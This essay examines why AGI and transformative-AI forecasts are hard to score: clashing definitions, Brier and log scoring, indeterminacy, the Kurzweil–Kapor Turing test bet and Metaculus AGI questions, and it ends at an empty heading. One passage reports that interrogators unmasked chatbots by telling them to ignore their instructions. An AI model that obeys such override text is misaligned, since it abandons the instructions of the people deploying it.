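# Why forecasts of transformative AI are hard to resolve: stated belief and objective outcome

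## What it takes to say a forecast was right

Forecasts of transformative artificial intelligence are claims about when AI systems will match people across most kinds of work, or will change the world about as much as farming or the steam engine did. Researchers give such forecasts in surveys, amateurs and professionals post them on public platforms, and heads of companies offer them in interviews. Most can be reduced to a statement like "AGI by 2030, 40%", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Such forecasts are harder to check than a forecast of rain, because everyone knows by the next evening whether it rained, and hardly anyone disputes what rain is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that language models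 largely drafted and people checked, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

A statement like "AGI by 2030, 40%" conflates four things that can differ. The forecaster's credence is the probability she privately gives the claim. The stated forecast is the number she writes down in answer to a particular wording. The target event is whatever the person who posed the question meant to ask about. The resolution is a ruling of yes, no or ambiguous, made by a resolver (a person, committee, company or crowd) who applies written criteria.

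Researchers have long worried about the gap between credence and stated forecast. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978), written under a contract from the American defence research agency DARPA, is a guide for interviewers who elicit probabilities from experts. It treats a probability as a person's degree of belief in an event, and uses "bias" for any discrepancy, conscious or not, between an expert's answer and what the expert's knowledge supports. The manual gives less attention to the gap between target event and resolution, because a good interviewer can usually close that gap by rewording the question, but with AGI the rewording is most of the difficulty.

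### Three targets and no agreed test

Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Anyone resolving a forecast by this definition would have to decide whether "most" means most occupations, most hours or most wages, and which humans to compare the systems with. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told an interviewer in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that the two of them would probably not agree even on the year it arrived.

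Others have tried to be more exact. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels from "Emerging" to "Superhuman" and separately divided systems into narrow and general. As Scientific American points out, they did not specify which tasks to use, how many tasks make a system general, or how to fix the human level of skill. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize the division and prefer five grades of generality. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, follows psychologists' approach and sets the bar at the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult, measured with a battery of tests across ten domains. GPT-4 scored 27% on that scale and GPT-5 scored 57%. The paper's definition covers human-level AI, not economically valuable AI, so a system could meet it without meeting OpenAI's. François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency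 in learning new skills and rejects performance as the measure.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that such proposals describe different quantities, not different estimates of one quantity. He tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the performance-based family. It did not hold under three others, and the result for the economic family was inconclusive because evidence that AI was replacing labour was lacking. He alone chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but the same system can still count as AGI under one definition and not under another on the same evidence.

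The large surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and they tell respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. This is tighter than most definitions of AGI but no easier to check, because nobody can list every task and feasibility concerns what machines could do if somebody built them. For narrower milestones in the same survey, Grace and colleagues explained "feasible" as meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement the milestone within a year if it chose to. On that reading, HLMI might arrive in a year when no laboratory chose to build it, and the person resolving the forecast would have no system to examine.

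Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often translate this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour. Growth figures at least exist, but they can show a technology's effects long after its adoption. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They doubt that AI must follow the same course, since software spreads faster than wiring. If it did, a resolver would have to choose between the year the decisive system existed, the year firms adopted it and the year the statistics changed. A computer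 scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be correct.

### Scoring a probability

When the outcome is clear, forecasters grade probabilities with a scoring rule. The most common is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A lower score is better. A forecast of 40% scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if the event happens and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With the sign reversed, lower is again better, and the same forecast scores 0.92 if the event happens and 0.51 if it does not.

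Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting her true credence. A forecaster whose credence is 40% assigns probability 0.4 to a yes and 0.6 to a no, so she can calculate the expected penalty for each number she might state. For contrast, the last column of the table shows the plain distance between forecast and outcome, a rule that looks just as reasonable.

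| Stated forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic penalty | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | infinite | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 60% | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.52 |

Under the Brier and logarithmic rules, she minimizes her expected penalty by stating her honest 40%. Under plain distance, she would do best to state 0%, and anyone with a credence above one half would do best to state 100%. For the Brier rule, with credence c and stated forecast r, the expected score is c(1 − r)² + (1 − c)r², which rearranges to c(1 − c) + (r − c)². She can't change the first term, and the second is zero when r equals c and grows as r moves away from c in either direction. For the logarithmic rule, the expected penalty is lowest where c/r = (1 − c)/(1 − r), which is true only at r = c. The two rules differ mainly in how they penalize near-certain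 forecasts. The penalty for stating 0% is at most 1 point under the Brier rule but has no limit under the logarithmic rule.

Neither formula yields a score until someone records the outcome as 1 or 0. Without an outcome, a 40% forecast could have a Brier score of 0.36, if the event happened, or 0.16, if it didn't. Renooij, in *Forecast Verification and the Uncertain Truth*, notes that existing scores require an observer to establish the outcome with certainty, though in practice it is often uncertain, and proposes a score that accounts for this. That helps when there is a true outcome but the observer is unsure of it. Other methods ignore the outcome and grade forecasters against one another, but they have weaknesses too.

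Even when the outcome is known, a single event settles little about whether a forecast was right. Events given 10% should happen about one time in ten, so a forecaster who gave 10% to something that happened was not necessarily wrong, even though people often say she was. If ten independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The right standard is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies across a set of forecasts. If a person gives 10% to a hundred separate events and twenty-five of them happen, her forecasts are poorly calibrated. A single occurrence is still some evidence. If Ann gave an event 10% and Ben gave it 60%, and it happens, an onlooker who had trusted them equally should now favour Ben by six to one, though Ann's forecast has not been refuted.

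It takes around a hundred questions to tell a forecaster's skill from luck, according to *the forecasting proficiency test*, an essay by a participant in the Good Judgment Project (the tournament that first identified superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions). The arrival of AGI is one event. A forecaster can create more questions by asking about 2028, 2030 and 2035, but the answers are so closely correlated that they add much less evidence than independent questions would. Good calibration on other topics is useful, but it is measured on questions with short deadlines and clear outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee accuracy on an unprecedented event.

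### The clairvoyant's question

Decision analysts use the clairvoyance test to check whether a question is clear enough to be given a probability. A question passes if a clairvoyant who sees the whole future, but will not exercise judgement on the asker's behalf, could answer it without first asking what it means. Staël von Holstein and Matheson give "the price of wheat in 1980" as an example that fails. The clairvoyant would need to know how much wheat, of what kind, on what date, at which exchange, and whether to give the buying or the selling price. Their repaired version specifies 10,000 bushels, the Chicago exchange and the close of trading on 30 June 1980, and she can answer it with one number.

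A clairvoyant who could see every AI system that will exist by 2030, and everything each of them will do, would still have to ask which humans we mean before she could say whether any system was human-level. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues formally that "performs at the level of a human" lacks a reference point, because people differ in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no standard distribution of tasks or agreed way to add abilities up. Aguilera Briones adds the conditions of access and effort. The clairvoyant would also have to ask whether the human gets a search engine, a week or a colleague to consult, and whether the machine gets a thousand attempts, since each answer can change the verdict.

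One could make a similar repair here by asking whether, before 31 December 2030, an AI system will score at or above the median of a specified sample of adults on a specified edition of a specified test, within the published time limit. The clairvoyant could answer that at once. But this repair changes the original question much more than the wheat repair did. Wheat prices on different days and exchanges mostly move together, so specifying one price still gives people nearly what they wanted to know about wheat in 1980. A test score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the target event, and a system might reach it years before or after it could hold down an ordinary job. Turing made the first famous repair of this kind when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game.

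### From a belief to the number a forecaster should state

Once the criteria and the target have separated, a forecaster who wants a good score should forecast the criteria. The question can resolve yes in two ways. The target event may happen and the resolver declare it, or the event may fail to happen and the resolver declare it anyway. The two routes exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

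P(resolves yes) = P(event) × P(yes | event) + P(no event) × P(yes | no event)

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 60% chance of AGI, in her own sense of the word, by 2030. If it comes, she thinks the question has only a 70% chance of resolving yes, because the laboratory might keep the system to itself or nobody might run the required test in time. If AGI doesn't come, she thinks the question still has a 5% chance of resolving yes, perhaps because a narrow system trained on similar tests passes. She should therefore state a 44% chance of a yes (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.44), even though she believes there is a 60% chance of AGI.

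This is honest, and a proper scoring rule rewards it. Given her own beliefs, stating 44% has an expected Brier score of about 0.246, while stating 60% has a worse one of 0.272. The rule guarantees that she gets her best expected score by honestly reporting her credence in the resolution, but this guarantee doesn't extend to her credence in AGI.

Readers of her forecast see the 44% but seldom the reasoning, so it is harder for them than for her to tell how likely she thinks AGI is. Another forecaster might think the criteria are loose, with a 95% chance of resolving yes if AGI comes and a 30% chance if it does not. If he also states 44%, his credence in AGI is (0.44 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 22%. She thinks AGI is nearly three times as likely as he does, even though they gave the same forecast.

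On the first forecaster's figures, a yes would be strong evidence that AGI had arrived, because 0.42 of its 0.44 probability, about 95%, comes from worlds with AGI. A no would be much weaker evidence against AGI, because 0.18 of its 0.56 probability comes from worlds where AGI arrived but didn't meet the criteria. So even after an undisputed no, she should still give a 32% probability to AGI having arrived.

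Ambiguous resolutions also affect the probability a forecaster should state. If they aren't scored, she should give the probability of a yes given that the question is scored. If she thinks there is a 14% chance that the question resolves as ambiguous and keeps her 44% for a yes, she should state 0.44 / 0.86, or 51%, which is seven points higher even though her expectations about AI haven't changed.

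Sarma and colleagues suspect that prediction markets give earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions, because a platform must write criteria that someone can verify, which makes the target narrower and easier to hit. In terms of the formula, they are claiming that P(yes | no event) is often well above 5%. This is plausible for criteria built on tests. Criteria that combine several demanding requirements could have the opposite effect, because a single requirement that nobody checks is enough to prevent a yes resolution.

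### When the word has no settled meaning

The formula assumes that the event either happens or does not. That assumption is fine for a secret system in a laboratory. People outside may never learn whether the system existed, but there is a fact about it, which the clairvoyant knows, so their uncertainty is about the world. If everyone knows exactly what a system can do and still disputes whether it is AGI, more knowledge will not settle the dispute, which may be about what "AGI" means.

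Philosophers call the second condition indeterminacy. Hartry Field gives an example in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Before Newton, people said "heavier than" without distinguishing mass from weight, and on the surface of the earth they had no need to. Suppose an object on the moon has more mass than an object on earth but weighs less. Field says there is no fact of the matter about whether it is "heavier" in their sense, because their usage didn't settle which of the two relations they meant. Where both relations agree, what they said was plainly true or false. He distinguishes this from questions about the inside of a black hole, which may have answers that nobody can ever learn.

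"AGI" looks much like "heavier than". While machines met none of its definitions, nobody had to choose between them. A system that meets some definitions but not others is like the object on the moon. Some philosophers, most prominently Timothy Williamson, would object that every vague word has an exact boundary that we cannot find, so an all-knowing being could say whether such a system was AGI. Field finds this unbelievable. A resolver does not have to settle the dispute, because a boundary that nobody can find cannot help resolve a question.

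A forecaster's 40% chance of "AGI" by 2030 is often an average over several definitions of the word. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that by 2030 an AI will match a well-educated adult on a battery of tests, 30% that one will outperform people at most paid work, and 5% that there will be high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). If she weights these as meanings of "AGI" at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, her overall forecast is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.40.

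If the test battery has been passed by 2030 but the other two bars are unmet, her three component forecasts get Brier scores of 0.16, 0.09 and 0.0025. Her weighted average can't be scored until someone decides how to count that outcome. It scores 0.36 if the outcome counts as a yes and 0.16 if it counts as a no. If the outcome counts as half true, because she gave the test battery half the weight, the score is 0.01, which looks superb but mostly reflects her own choice of weights. A colleague who has the same expectations for all three components, but gives HLMI half the weight and the test battery two tenths, would have stated 23.5%, more than sixteen points below her forecast.

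The weights might instead be her probabilities for which definition a particular resolver will apply. In that case the 40% is an ordinary forecast and can be scored like any other, though the score will partly depend on how well she predicted the resolver's choice. If no resolver exists and the weights express only how she understands the word, no later observation can count for or against them.

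There is also disagreement about whether averaging is the right response to indeterminacy. One school holds that a person should reject an indeterminate claim instead of half-believing it. *Indeterminacy and Triviality* describes this as a minority position, yet derives it from a single principle and a few modest additional premises, and treats the result as a puzzle. If we assume that a system that meets a harder definition also meets the easier ones, the forecaster above would, on this view, give 5% to a clear yes, 40% to a clear no, and 55% to futures in which neither "AGI has arrived" nor "AGI has not arrived" should be believed. A Brier score can't handle that answer, because it takes one probability for yes and assumes that the rest goes to no. She could instead report the whole range from 5% to 60%. This somewhat resembles a view discussed in *Vagueness and imprecise credence*, that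 a set of probability functions represents a person's beliefs better than a single one does, but a resolver would not know which end of the range to score.

So the 40% can misreport what she thinks, and the predictions that make it up can prove right or wrong. As a forecast of AGI, it is neither right nor wrong until somebody defines AGI, and anyone who does that after the event also decides whether the forecast was right. The obvious precaution is to agree on the terms in advance, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor did when they bet on the Turing test.

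## The Kurzweil–Kapor bet on the Turing test

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges typed messages with people and a machine she cannot see, and the machine passes if she can't reliably pick it out. In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002) predicted that no computer would pass by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, a charity that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

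Neither man stated a probability. Accepting a bet at even stakes shows only that Kurzweil's credence was above one half and Kapor's below it. The arguments they published with the bet reveal more about what they believed.

### Why both men trusted the test

Kurzweil's argument, printed beside Kapor's, is that written language can represent all human thinking, so a competent judge who moves freely between current events, childhood memories and feelings can soon touch on most of what a person knows. In his view, "there is no set of tricks or simpler algorithms" that would get a machine through a properly designed test without human-level intelligence. The machine is also at a disadvantage because it must invent a human life and keep the story consistent, which most people would do badly.

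Kapor argued that a machine would fail the test because it had no human experience. People have bodies, senses and emotions, and much of what they know about these is tacit and has never been written down, so a machine that learned from books would lack it. He allowed that a computer might get a perfect score on the SAT or win at *Jeopardy*, which reward stored facts, but he wrote that "without human experiences, a computer cannot fool a smart judge bent on exposing it". His argument is about impersonating a person, so an extremely capable machine could still fail the test, and Kapor could win the bet even if AI did most paid work.

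The outcome of the bet will also be weak evidence about Kurzweil's reasoning. He based his date on reverse engineering the brain, and expected scanners the size of blood cells to be travelling through its capillaries within 20 to 25 years. Today's language models learned to converse mainly from text, which is much closer to the book learning that Kapor expected to fail. If such a model wins Kurzweil the bet, he will have been right about the date but largely wrong about how machines would get there, and Kapor's point about tacit knowledge will look weak.

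### The rules

Kurzweil (2002) set out the rules, prepared in consultation with Kapor, in *A wager on the Turing test*. A committee of three resolves the bet. Kurzweil or his designee takes one seat, Kapor or his designee takes another, and those two choose a third member to represent a middle position. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation appoints the third member.

The committee picks three judges and three human foils, who compete with the machine to seem human and must be strangers to the judges. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text message for two hours. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. Candidates may lie about their histories. Each judge then calls every candidate human or machine, and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the machine must meet two conditions:

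- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- Its median rank, the middle one of its three ranks, is at least equal to the median rank of two or more of the three foils.

These rules settle several of the questions a clairvoyant would have to ask about "human-level". They define a human as a person as of 2001, with no genetic or machine enhancement and no external computer boosting their intelligence. On a strict reading, a judge could not ask a chatbot for help. But the committee decides how skilled the judges should be, which foils to use, what instructions to give and how to break its own deadlocks. A clairvoyant would have to foresee the committee's rulings, because she could not work them out from the rules.

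Kurzweil and Kapor can change the rules by agreement, or the committee can if either man is unavailable, but only if the rules are inconsistent, unfair, infeasible, or at odds with Turing's intent of "determining human-level intelligence in a machine". The last ground allows them to revise the rules to better measure human-level intelligence, which is what the bet is about. Kapor could cite it to ask for a stricter procedure if a machine seemed likely to pass by some trick, and Kurzweil could cite it if judges kept spotting a machine because it knew too much. But while both men are available, both must consent to a change, and whoever benefits from the existing wording has a reason to refuse.

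### How a perfect imitator would fare

We can check the criteria by imagining that the test includes a machine nobody can tell from a person. Suppose that judges call a real person human 70% of the time, slightly less than the 75% we would get if they knew that exactly one of the four participants was a machine and guessed which. If the judges decide independently, the chance that at least two of the three call the machine human is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

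The ranking condition is harder. The two candidates with the highest median ranks always satisfy it, because each ties or beats at least two others. A machine that is interchangeable with the three foils therefore has at least a 50% chance of satisfying it. Ties raise the chance slightly, to 9/16 (56%) if every judge ranks at random.

If a judge's verdicts were independent of her rankings, the chance of meeting both conditions would be 0.784 × 0.5625, or 44%. But a judge who calls a candidate human will tend to rank it higher, which raises the chance towards its maximum of 56%. So a perfect imitator, or a fourth human secretly entered in the machine's place, would fail a single trial about half the time.

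A test session consists of at least three such trials, but the published rules don't say how to combine their results. The table shows a perfect imitator's chance of passing a session of three independent trials under three possible readings of the rules.

| Passes needed in three trials | If it passes each trial with probability 44% | If it passes each trial with probability 56% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 83% | 92% |
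| Two | 41% | 59% |
| Three | 9% | 18% |

The closing clause, under which Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029, fits best with the first row. That reading would make the bet easy to win through repeated attempts. The Long Now Foundation may have to run two sessions before the final one in 2029, making nine trials at three per session. A mediocre machine with a 20% chance of passing each trial would have an 87% chance of passing at least once. The committee might therefore prefer to require a majority of trials, but a perfect imitator would then fail a single session roughly half the time, and a win for Kapor would be weak evidence about whether such a machine existed.

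Kapor also wins by default if a machine could pass but nobody enters it. The rules plan for a final session in 2029, so some computer will presumably take the test. Whoever calls a session must select or provide the computer, and a committee member who calls one of the earlier sessions must also find the money. The laboratories have little reason to build a contestant, because the test was "largely abandoned as a formal AI benchmark years ago", according to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from a Cambridge research centre. A trader on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, argued that no company will train a model to lie as well as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules. The trader thought that Kurzweil might concede for that reason, or that Kapor might concede if he came to believe that AI could pass but that its makers had trained it to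 be honest.

### Shorter tests that machines have passed

Several machines have passed tests far less demanding than the bet's 24 hours of interviews. In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman was reported to have passed the Turing test. Kurzweil could have claimed the money, but according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he instead posted a transcript that showed the chatbot's failings and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. When the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the result was rigorous enough to settle the bet, Kapor answered "Not at all". Since both men agreed that it was not, the committee was not needed.

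The next claim was much better supported. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) is the peer-reviewed version of a study that first circulated in 2025. Its participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine simultaneously for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. If interrogators could not tell the two apart, they would choose the machine half the time.

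Over 1,023 games, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and the open model LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time. Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without that persona, their rates fell to 36% and 38%. Interrogators chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, so they could recognise a weak machine.

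Interrogators chose the machine over a real person 73% of the time, so it seemed more human to them than the humans did. Under the bet's ranking condition, such a machine would do better than the perfect imitator above, which can only match the human foils. But the rate depends on who is judging. Undergraduates picked LLaMa with its persona 45% of the time, while online workers picked it 65% of the time. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the model to ignore its instructions, though few tried either. A committee seeking three strong judges would presumably pick people who know such methods.

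Jones and Bergen then ran a fifteen-minute version with 205 online workers and 396 games, in which GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5. The median conversation had 22 messages, compared with 8 per game in the shorter version. Both models kept success rates above 50%, according to La Nación's *La inteligencia artificial logró hacerse pasar por humana en una prueba clásica*. This weakens the objection that interrogators ran out of time, although the bet gives a judge two hours with each candidate separately. In the shorter version, interrogators were more accurate against LLaMa in games that lasted longer, which hints that time matters, but the effect for all models together was too small to distinguish from chance.

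Few longer games have been run so far. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a test in Finnish with no time limit, expecting that a less common language with a distinctive colloquial form would expose ChatGPT 5.2. The 36 games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges who took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human were right in only 2 of 23 rounds, because most of the colloquial Finnish came from the model.

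The test was somewhat less demanding than its long duration suggests. Participants asked only about five questions per game while also answering another judge's questions. The researchers also told the model how long the person's answer was, which removed length as a clue. With 36 games, the 95% interval for the share of right verdicts minus the share of wrong ones runs from about −30 to +36 percentage points, so the judges could have been fairly good at spotting the model without the study detecting it.

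Results from group conversations are less clear. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports an experiment that put 17 people and 19 language models into mixed discussions where everyone judged everyone else. Participants still sometimes took models for people, but could also recognise some human traits.

None of these experiments comes close to meeting the bet's conditions. They do make it hard to argue that a machine needs a human body or a human past to impersonate a person fluently for fifteen minutes. They also raise doubts about Kurzweil's premise. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators relied much more on writing style and the flow of conversation than on knowledge or reasoning, and question how well the test measures intelligence. A two-hour interview by a determined expert may measure it better, but nobody has shown that yet.

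### Two crowds and one bet

Forecasters on two public platforms have given the bet different odds. Barnett (2020) put it to users of the forecasting site Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. In late October 2025, 525 forecasters together gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. Traders in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him 60% in July 2025. Two other markets on the bet were at 52% and 55% in November, according to a list beside Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*.

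The gap of 25 to 33 points could reflect disagreement about whether a machine will be able to do what the bet asks by 2029 or about whether such a machine would win, and the published odds fit both explanations equally well. Take 85% for Metaculus and 55% for Manifold, and suppose both crowds think Kurzweil has a 5% chance of winning even if no machine can really do what the bet asks. If both also think a capable machine would have a 90% chance of winning, then Metaculus forecasters put the probability of such a machine at 94% and Manifold traders put it at 59%. If both instead put the probability of a capable machine by 2029 at 90%, then Metaculus forecasters give that machine a 94% chance of winning and Manifold traders give it 61%.

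The lack of a rule for combining trials could by itself produce a gap this large. A forecaster who was certain that a perfect imitator would take part in the final session, and ignored the earlier sessions, should state 83% to 92% if one pass is enough and 41% to 59% if the committee requires two out of three. The Metaculus figure falls in the first range and Manifold's November figures in the second. Nothing indicates that either crowd made this calculation, but two people with identical beliefs about AI could honestly give these two different answers.

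Procedure seems to affect the Manifold price. The July market pays out for Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he won, and its creator added that no other Turing test would count. Traders who worried about honest models and concessions were thinking about how the bet would end rather than what AI can do. Kurzweil's odds also fell during the year Jones and Bergen first reported their results. The market that stood at 52% in November had been at 64% in February, according to the related questions listed beside Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

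A related market moved further in the same direction. Traders on Manifold's *AGI When?* forecast the year in which an AI could pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test, with the bet's rules suggested as one possible standard. The expected year moved from 2032 in December 2025 to 2046 by May 2026, although AI systems did not get worse at conversation in those five months. An expected year is sensitive to small bets on distant dates, and play-money traders have little reason to correct a price that won't pay out for years. The shift may therefore be mostly noise, and in either case it is a poor guide to what traders think of AI.

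The Metaculus figure is hard to reconcile with another forecast on the same site. In Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), 175 forecasters gave a median date of 10 May 2029, with the middle half of the forecast running from November 2026 to October 2033. That implies a probability between 50% and 75%, probably near the lower end, of a pass before 2030. The Metaculus figure for the bet is some 30 points higher, even though the bet demands much the same feat and also requires a committee to certify it. Different people answered the two questions, and some may not have updated old forecasts, but the difference within Metaculus is still about as large as the difference between Metaculus and Manifold.

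Either platform could separate the two kinds of doubt by splitting the question. Forecasters would first estimate the probability that the final session takes place with a leading model instructed to impersonate a person, then the probability that the model passes if that session takes place. Only the second estimate would be mainly about AI, and it would also depend on how many of the three trials the model has to pass.

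## Metaculus's two questions on general AI

Two long-running Metaculus questions each require a single AI system to pass four unrelated tests, whereas the Kurzweil–Kapor bet relies on one test to show human-level intelligence. The easier question is about "weakly general AI" and the harder one is about "general AI". People often quote the median dates from these questions as forecasts of AGI. Neither question has resolved.

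### The two checklists

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posed the easier question on 18 January 2020. It first appeared under a bolder title, as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and the same four requirements survived the change of name:

- The system reliably passes a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". The Loebner Prize was a yearly chatbot contest, and its silver medal was for a program that passed a text-only Turing test. No program ever won it.
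- It scores at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. In "the lorry could not go under the bridge because it was too low", "it" is the bridge. Change "low" to "tall" and "it" becomes the lorry.
- It matches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of an SAT, the American university entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020. It has to work from images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
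- It learns the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explores all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

According to the question's text, a typical college-educated person could easily do all four tasks. The system must also be "unified", which rules out combining four separate programs that each specialise in one task. It must be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or name the objects it sees while playing.

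The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), followed that August, with tasks that at least some people can complete. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy, gives the criteria in full. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio as well as text, with judges instructed to unmask the machine. It must be able to control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from ordinary written instructions. It must average 90% on a broad set of exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. It must also solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS with its first answer to each. The system must again be unified.

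This harder question can resolve by any of three routes, whichever comes first:

1. Somebody demonstrates a system that meets all four requirements.
2. The developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can meet them.
3. A committee of the question's author and two AI experts he has chosen in good faith rules by majority vote that a system qualifies.

The easier question's original wording includes the first two routes and uses the committee only to settle disputes. For both questions, the author casts one of the committee's three votes and chooses the people who cast the other two, whereas neither Kurzweil nor Kapor controls a majority of their committee. Both questions resolve to the day when the public first learned of the system and its capabilities, even if the ruling comes much later.

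### What current systems have and have not done

Ability is mostly no longer the obstacle. The table gives a rough judgement for each item, and the right-hand column matters more than the middle one.

| Requirement | Do systems of 2025–26 have the ability? | What stands in the way of a yes |
|---|---|---|
| *Easier question* | | |
| Winograd schemas | Almost certainly | Very little |
| SAT mathematics | Yes, by a wide margin | Outsiders can't check the limit on SAT exams in training |
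| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Probably | Somebody has to run it under the stated limits |
| Loebner-type Turing test | Probably, against casual judges | The contest no longer exists |
| *Harder question* | | |
| Exam questions | Yes, at about the required level | Very little |
| APPS programming problems | Very likely | Laboratories have moved on to newer tests |
| Two-hour Turing test | Unknown | Published trials have been shorter or less adversarial |
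| Model car | Doubtful | It needs a robot, a kit and a reason to bother |

The SAT requirement is now easy to meet but hard to verify. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the company's 2026 flagship model, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. A model that can do this will easily score 600 out of 800 on a school exam. But the training data of a model trained on much of the web very likely includes more than the nine SAT papers the requirement allows, and laboratories don't publish inventories of that data. Someone could train a new model with the exams filtered out, but this would be expensive, and nobody doubts that the model would pass.

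*Montezuma's Revenge* has a similar but milder problem. A language model may have read descriptions of the game's rooms before it sees the screen. The criteria limit it to visual inputs and standard controls while it learns, but don't cover prior reading. In *Is weakly general AI already possible*, a discussion from the time of GPT-4, one participant thought the items other than the Turing test were relatively easy, and was amused by the idea that a text-only system might fail to qualify only because it couldn't play a video game.

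The Turing test item can no longer be run as Anthony presumably imagined it. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, the Loebner Prize contest changed drastically in 2019, when it dropped its judges, and then ended. Another Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), attracted five forecasters, whose median was July 2031. It was due to stay open until March 2025, but Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous on 27 October 2021, about a month after it opened, presumably because the contest no longer existed.

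The weakly general AI question avoided that outcome because it includes the words "of the type that would win". A new test can count if it resembles the old one closely enough, and the committee would have to decide how close that is. The five-minute test that GPT-4.5 passed might or might not qualify. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* argues that this is the hardest of the four items because it is the only adversarial one. Unlike an exam paper, a judge adapts to expose the candidate. The result therefore depends on the choice of judges, which the question does not specify.

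The Loebner contest was a questionable measure even when it was running. Shieber (1993), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, examined its first edition and argued that it had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. He also thought such a contest was inappropriate for the technology of the day. The last objection is now dated, but the first two would still apply if a committee faithfully recreated the old format.

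Robotics is the one area where the ability of AI systems is itself in real doubt. In a survey of the forecasts on the LessWrong forum, Ånestrand found AI systems closest to meeting the harder question's language and reasoning items. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the strengths of several language models carried over to the physical world by giving them control of a range of robot bodies, including a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot. Experiments like these could eventually lead to an AI system that assembles the model car, but building a detailed kit from its manual is a much longer and more delicate job than moving a limb on command. A laboratory interested in useful robots would also have little reason to choose a model Ferrari as the task.

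### Why the last item sets the date

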